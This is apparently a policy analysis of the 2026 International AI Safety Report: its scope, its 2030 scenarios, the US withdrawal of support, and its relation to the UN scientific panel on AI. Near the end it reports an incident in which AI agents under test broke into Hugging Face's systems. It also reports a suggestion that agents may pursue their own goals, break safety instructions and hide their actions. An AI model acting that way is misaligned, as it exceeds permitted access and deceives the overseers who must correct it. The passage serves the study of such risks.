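The new edition covers fewer risks than the 2025 Report and says more about the future. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, did not support it.

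### A narrower focus

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) restrict the second edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They omit bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 Report covered. Market concentration no longer has its own section, although the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes in a foreword that the edition reviews "concentration of power".

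Of the eight remaining subjects, four concern deliberate misuse: criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The other four are unreliable systems, loss of human control over AI, effects on jobs, and effects on human autonomy.

"Emerging" is a loose label for some of these. The press release carried by PR Newswire highlights fake nude images and cites a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in undressing women. That harm is already widespread and probably doesn't require a frontier model. Bias, however, can affect the most capable models as much as any others. The definition alone therefore doesn't explain which subjects stayed.

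Bengio's foreword gives a better explanation. He writes that the evidence on emerging risks is highly uncertain, which makes careful analysis especially valuable, and that a narrower Report complements other efforts, including the UN Panel. He made the change after "extensive consultation", though he doesn't say with whom. The introductory pages also cite in support the Bletchley Park declaration, in which governments stressed risks at the frontier of AI. But the declaration also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, so it could have justified the wider scope just as well.

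The UN Panel had no members when the 2026 Report came out, and it published nothing of substance until July. This division of labour therefore left the subjects that the Report had dropped without a current assessment from either body for five months.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) had already objected to this kind of narrowing. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they warned that a narrow scope could frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on AI's economic benefits. They also criticised the interim version for covering only risks and only general-purpose AI, which left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms. Vaishnaw expresses some of the same concern in his foreword, where he ties AI safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and to fair access to computing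 power and data. The 2026 Report has no section on either. The executive summary does cover benefits in healthcare, research and education, though only in a single paragraph.

### Scenarios for 2030

The other change of content was a fuller treatment of the future, based on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Bengio wanted to show policymakers the range of possible outcomes despite the uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues consider three paths to 2030 plausible:

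- Progress slows or stops, for example because developers run short of data or energy.
- Progress continues at its recent rate.
- Progress speeds up dramatically, for example because AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

On the middle path, experts expected that by 2030 AI would complete well-defined software tasks that take an engineer several days. In November 2026, Faisal reported that the best models could complete about a week's worth of human work, which suggests that AI reached this milestone more than three years early. The 2026 Report seems to require a high success rate, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a government that had planned only for the middle path would have been unprepared within a year. This is a reason to publish several scenarios rather than rely on the one that extends the current trend.

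### The reception in New Delhi

The 2025 Report had ended up in a back room in Paris, but the second edition had an hour-long session in New Delhi on 20 February. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises and transcribes the session.

Bengio named AI agents as the biggest change since 2025. Chatbot users see each answer before acting on it, but an agent can work for hours or days with passwords and internet access, so people oversee it less. He added that agents had begun to interact with one another and that the early signs were "a bit concerning".

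Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, used aviation to explain why a small country should care about AI safety. Singapore makes no aircraft, she said, but it couldn't run an air hub without paying attention to how others build and maintain them. She also warned that poorly targeted rules could give citizens a false promise of protection. Adam Beaumont, director of the UK AI Security Institute, wanted a wide range of outside organisations to test AI models, much as auditors check accounts.

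The session gave the Report publicity and a serious discussion, but it did little to test the findings. Lee Tiedrich, who moderated, and the panellist Alondra Nelson were both Senior Advisers to the 2026 Report, and Beaumont's institute houses much of the Secretariat. Teo was the only speaker without a role in the Report or a link to its staff, though Singapore has a seat on the Expert Advisory Panel. Still, Nelson pushed for more attention to harms short of catastrophe, such as manipulation, anxiety about jobs and damage to social cohesion.

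The most consequential idea for future editions was Bengio's suggestion to add a step between the evidence and the legislation, in which scientists would set out possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing among them. This would only just comply with the Report's ban on recommendations, because whoever lists the options also decides which to leave out. Under the current rules, that person would be the Chair.

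### The United States declines

The United States was involved from the start. It was among the countries that agreed at Bletchley Park to support the Report, and the 2025 Report names the US Department of Commerce. The writers finished that edition in December 2024, while President Biden was in office, and published it nine days after President Trump took office.

The new administration did not leave at once. The list of people advising Bengio on 4 July 2025 includes Abby Warren, the Commerce Department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology, as the American representative. In late November the Second Key Update still described the Expert Advisory Panel as having representatives from 30 countries, which includes the United States. That is weak evidence that the country was still taking part, since the sentence may have been carried over from an earlier text.

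The 2026 Report's list of countries did not include the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US had given feedback on earlier drafts but had declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and the reason the US declined remains unknown.

Officials may have objected to the text, or the decision may have been part of a general retreat from international commitments, since the US left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The Report's rules make the first explanation slightly less likely, because they allowed a nominee who disagreed with particular findings to stay on the list and put an objection in a footnote, as Ireland's did in the interim version. But a footnote would have done little to satisfy an administration that disliked the whole exercise or its emphasis on risk.

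The departure of the United States reduced the number of countries represented on the Expert Advisory Panel from 30 to 29. Including the UN, the EU and the OECD, the total fell from 33 to 32, so the 2026 Report could still describe its backers as "over 30 countries and international organisations". The phrase is accurate if it covers both groups together, but a reader could easily take it to mean more than 30 countries. The page on Bengio's website where he and colleagues present the edition is clearer, giving the figure of 29 nations.

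American researchers stayed involved. Nine of the 31 writers below the lead writers were at American universities, among them Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Princeton, and nine of the 24 Senior Advisers were at American universities or research institutions. Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft. The scientific loss was therefore probably small, though there may have been some. A nominee with access to staff at the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models before release could have spotted mistakes that outsiders would miss.

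The political loss was larger. Bengio thought that the more consensus there is around the world, the better. With China on the list and the United States off it, the Report can no longer show that the two leading AI powers accept the same account of the evidence. American officials who dislike a finding can now also point out that their government never backed it.

The Report can still influence American law without federal support. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution in August, summarises a private discussion among policy experts. According to the summary, the incident-reporting provisions of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, draw partly on the Report. Participants also noted that the Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law.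 These are stronger signs of practical use than any known for the Key Updates, although the discussion was anonymous and the summary is brief.

### How the UN Panel compares

The Report has left the wider subjects to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel's *FAQ* sets out how the Panel works, and the table compares it with the Report.

| | The Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
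| Mandate | Agreement at Bletchley Park, November 2023 | UN General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
| Who appoints the experts | The Chair, except for the Expert Advisory Panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who chose Bengio | The UK government | The 40 members, by election on 3 March 2026 |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
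| Governments' say over the text | Their nominees comment on drafts | None |
| Staff | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN technology office, with staff from two other UN bodies |
| Regular output | Full editions and Key Updates | Annual reports and thematic briefs |
| Main occasion | The AI summits | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

Neither body makes policy recommendations. The UN Panel has the stronger claim to represent the world, since its members come from all five UN regions and the Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries. No more than two members may share a nationality, which prevents any country from dominating but also limits the UN Panel to two Americans. The Report can include any number of experts from the United States, where much of the research happens.

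The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* page lists seven domains, including the environment, human rights, child safety, education and agriculture. These cover some of the topics the Report dropped, though none has bias or copyright in its title. Tanner and colleagues highlight the finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The Panel's report also documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health harms.

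The UN Panel's central argument is that good AI policy depends on evidence, yet policymakers who wait for firm evidence may miss their chance to prevent harm. The 2026 Report describes the same problem, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". The similarity is unsurprising, since Bengio leads both bodies.

The UN Panel's next publication, a brief issued on 21 September 2026, covered the subject that had been reserved for the Report. It dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions that researchers had long warned about and that had now occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability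 to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

The brief offers two interpretations of what happened. The milder one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it warns against treating that uncertainty as reassurance.

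The 2026 Report has a separate section on loss of control, and the Key Updates were meant to be short, fast papers on new developments. But the UN Panel produced this paper, about two months after experts discussed the breach at the Brookings event in July. The split between a Report on frontier risks and a UN Panel on everything else therefore lasted less than eight months in practice.

### Whether the world needs both

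The fullest case for two assessments predates the UN Panel. Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single body could do everything governments want:

- Including more countries builds political support but slows the work.
- Covering more topics attracts more governments but costs coherence.
- Insisting on peer-reviewed research protects rigour but excludes the newest information, much of which companies hold.

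They therefore proposed that the UN run a slow, broad process in which member states help write the findings, as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce a separate, annual report on the risks of advanced AI. The network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council could host this report, though each had drawbacks. They thought the UK-led process might have to continue in the meantime. Two of the paper's 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, later wrote for the 2026 Report, and Ng also wrote for the first edition, so the paper is not entirely independent of the Report.

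The UN Panel is annual and led by scientists, and governments do not approve its text. Pouget and colleagues had recommended a different body and warned against this combination, because it could dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from governments' involvement. Judging by the September brief, the dilution has not happened so far. But their case for two bodies depended on the two being good at different things, and the bodies that now exist are more alike than the ones they had in mind.

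This strengthens the case for a merger. One body could spare governments from reading two overlapping assessments and researchers from reviewing both, and it would give the Report the international home it still lacks. In its own account, the UN Panel does not acknowledge any duplication or mention the Report by name. It contrasts itself with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", which is not a fair description of a Report with two full editions.

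There are still good reasons to keep the Report and the UN Panel separate. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN Panel has a three-year remit and the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, while a change of leadership at the UN adds to the uncertainty. The overlap may also be useful, since participants in the Brookings discussion saw different international forums converging on the same risks, partly because of the two reports. And the Report has a standing team of writers and a formal review by companies, which would be hard to replace quickly. Until the UN Panel has shown that it can last, closer coordination looks wiser than a merger. Some coordination already exists, as Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, was also listed in July 2025 as the UN's representative among Bengio's advisers.

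### What is known about a third edition

As of early December 2026, neither Bengio nor the UK government appears to have announced a third edition or another Key Update. When the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources revised its page on the First Key Update in June, it still counted only two Key Updates. Both were out by the same point in 2025, so the pace seems to have slowed, though that doesn't mean the series has ended.

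Bengio told the New Delhi session that he was "committed to continue supporting such reporting". That does not commit him to chairing a third edition, and his work for the UN Panel would also fulfil it. The clearest public commitment of resources is still the UK's January 2025 promise to provide the Secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home, which they do not appear to have done.

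The summit calendar may explain the quiet, since every full edition so far has come out shortly before an AI summit and the next summit is later in the year than the last two. It will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of delivering the government's objectives, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Switzerland had secured funding for its summit by January 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), but that money is for the event, not the Report.

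A third edition timed for Geneva would probably appear in late spring or early summer 2027, about 16 months after the second. It would compete for attention with the UN Panel's next annual report, which is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May. If Bengio were still leading both, he would have to finish the two reports within a few weeks of each other.
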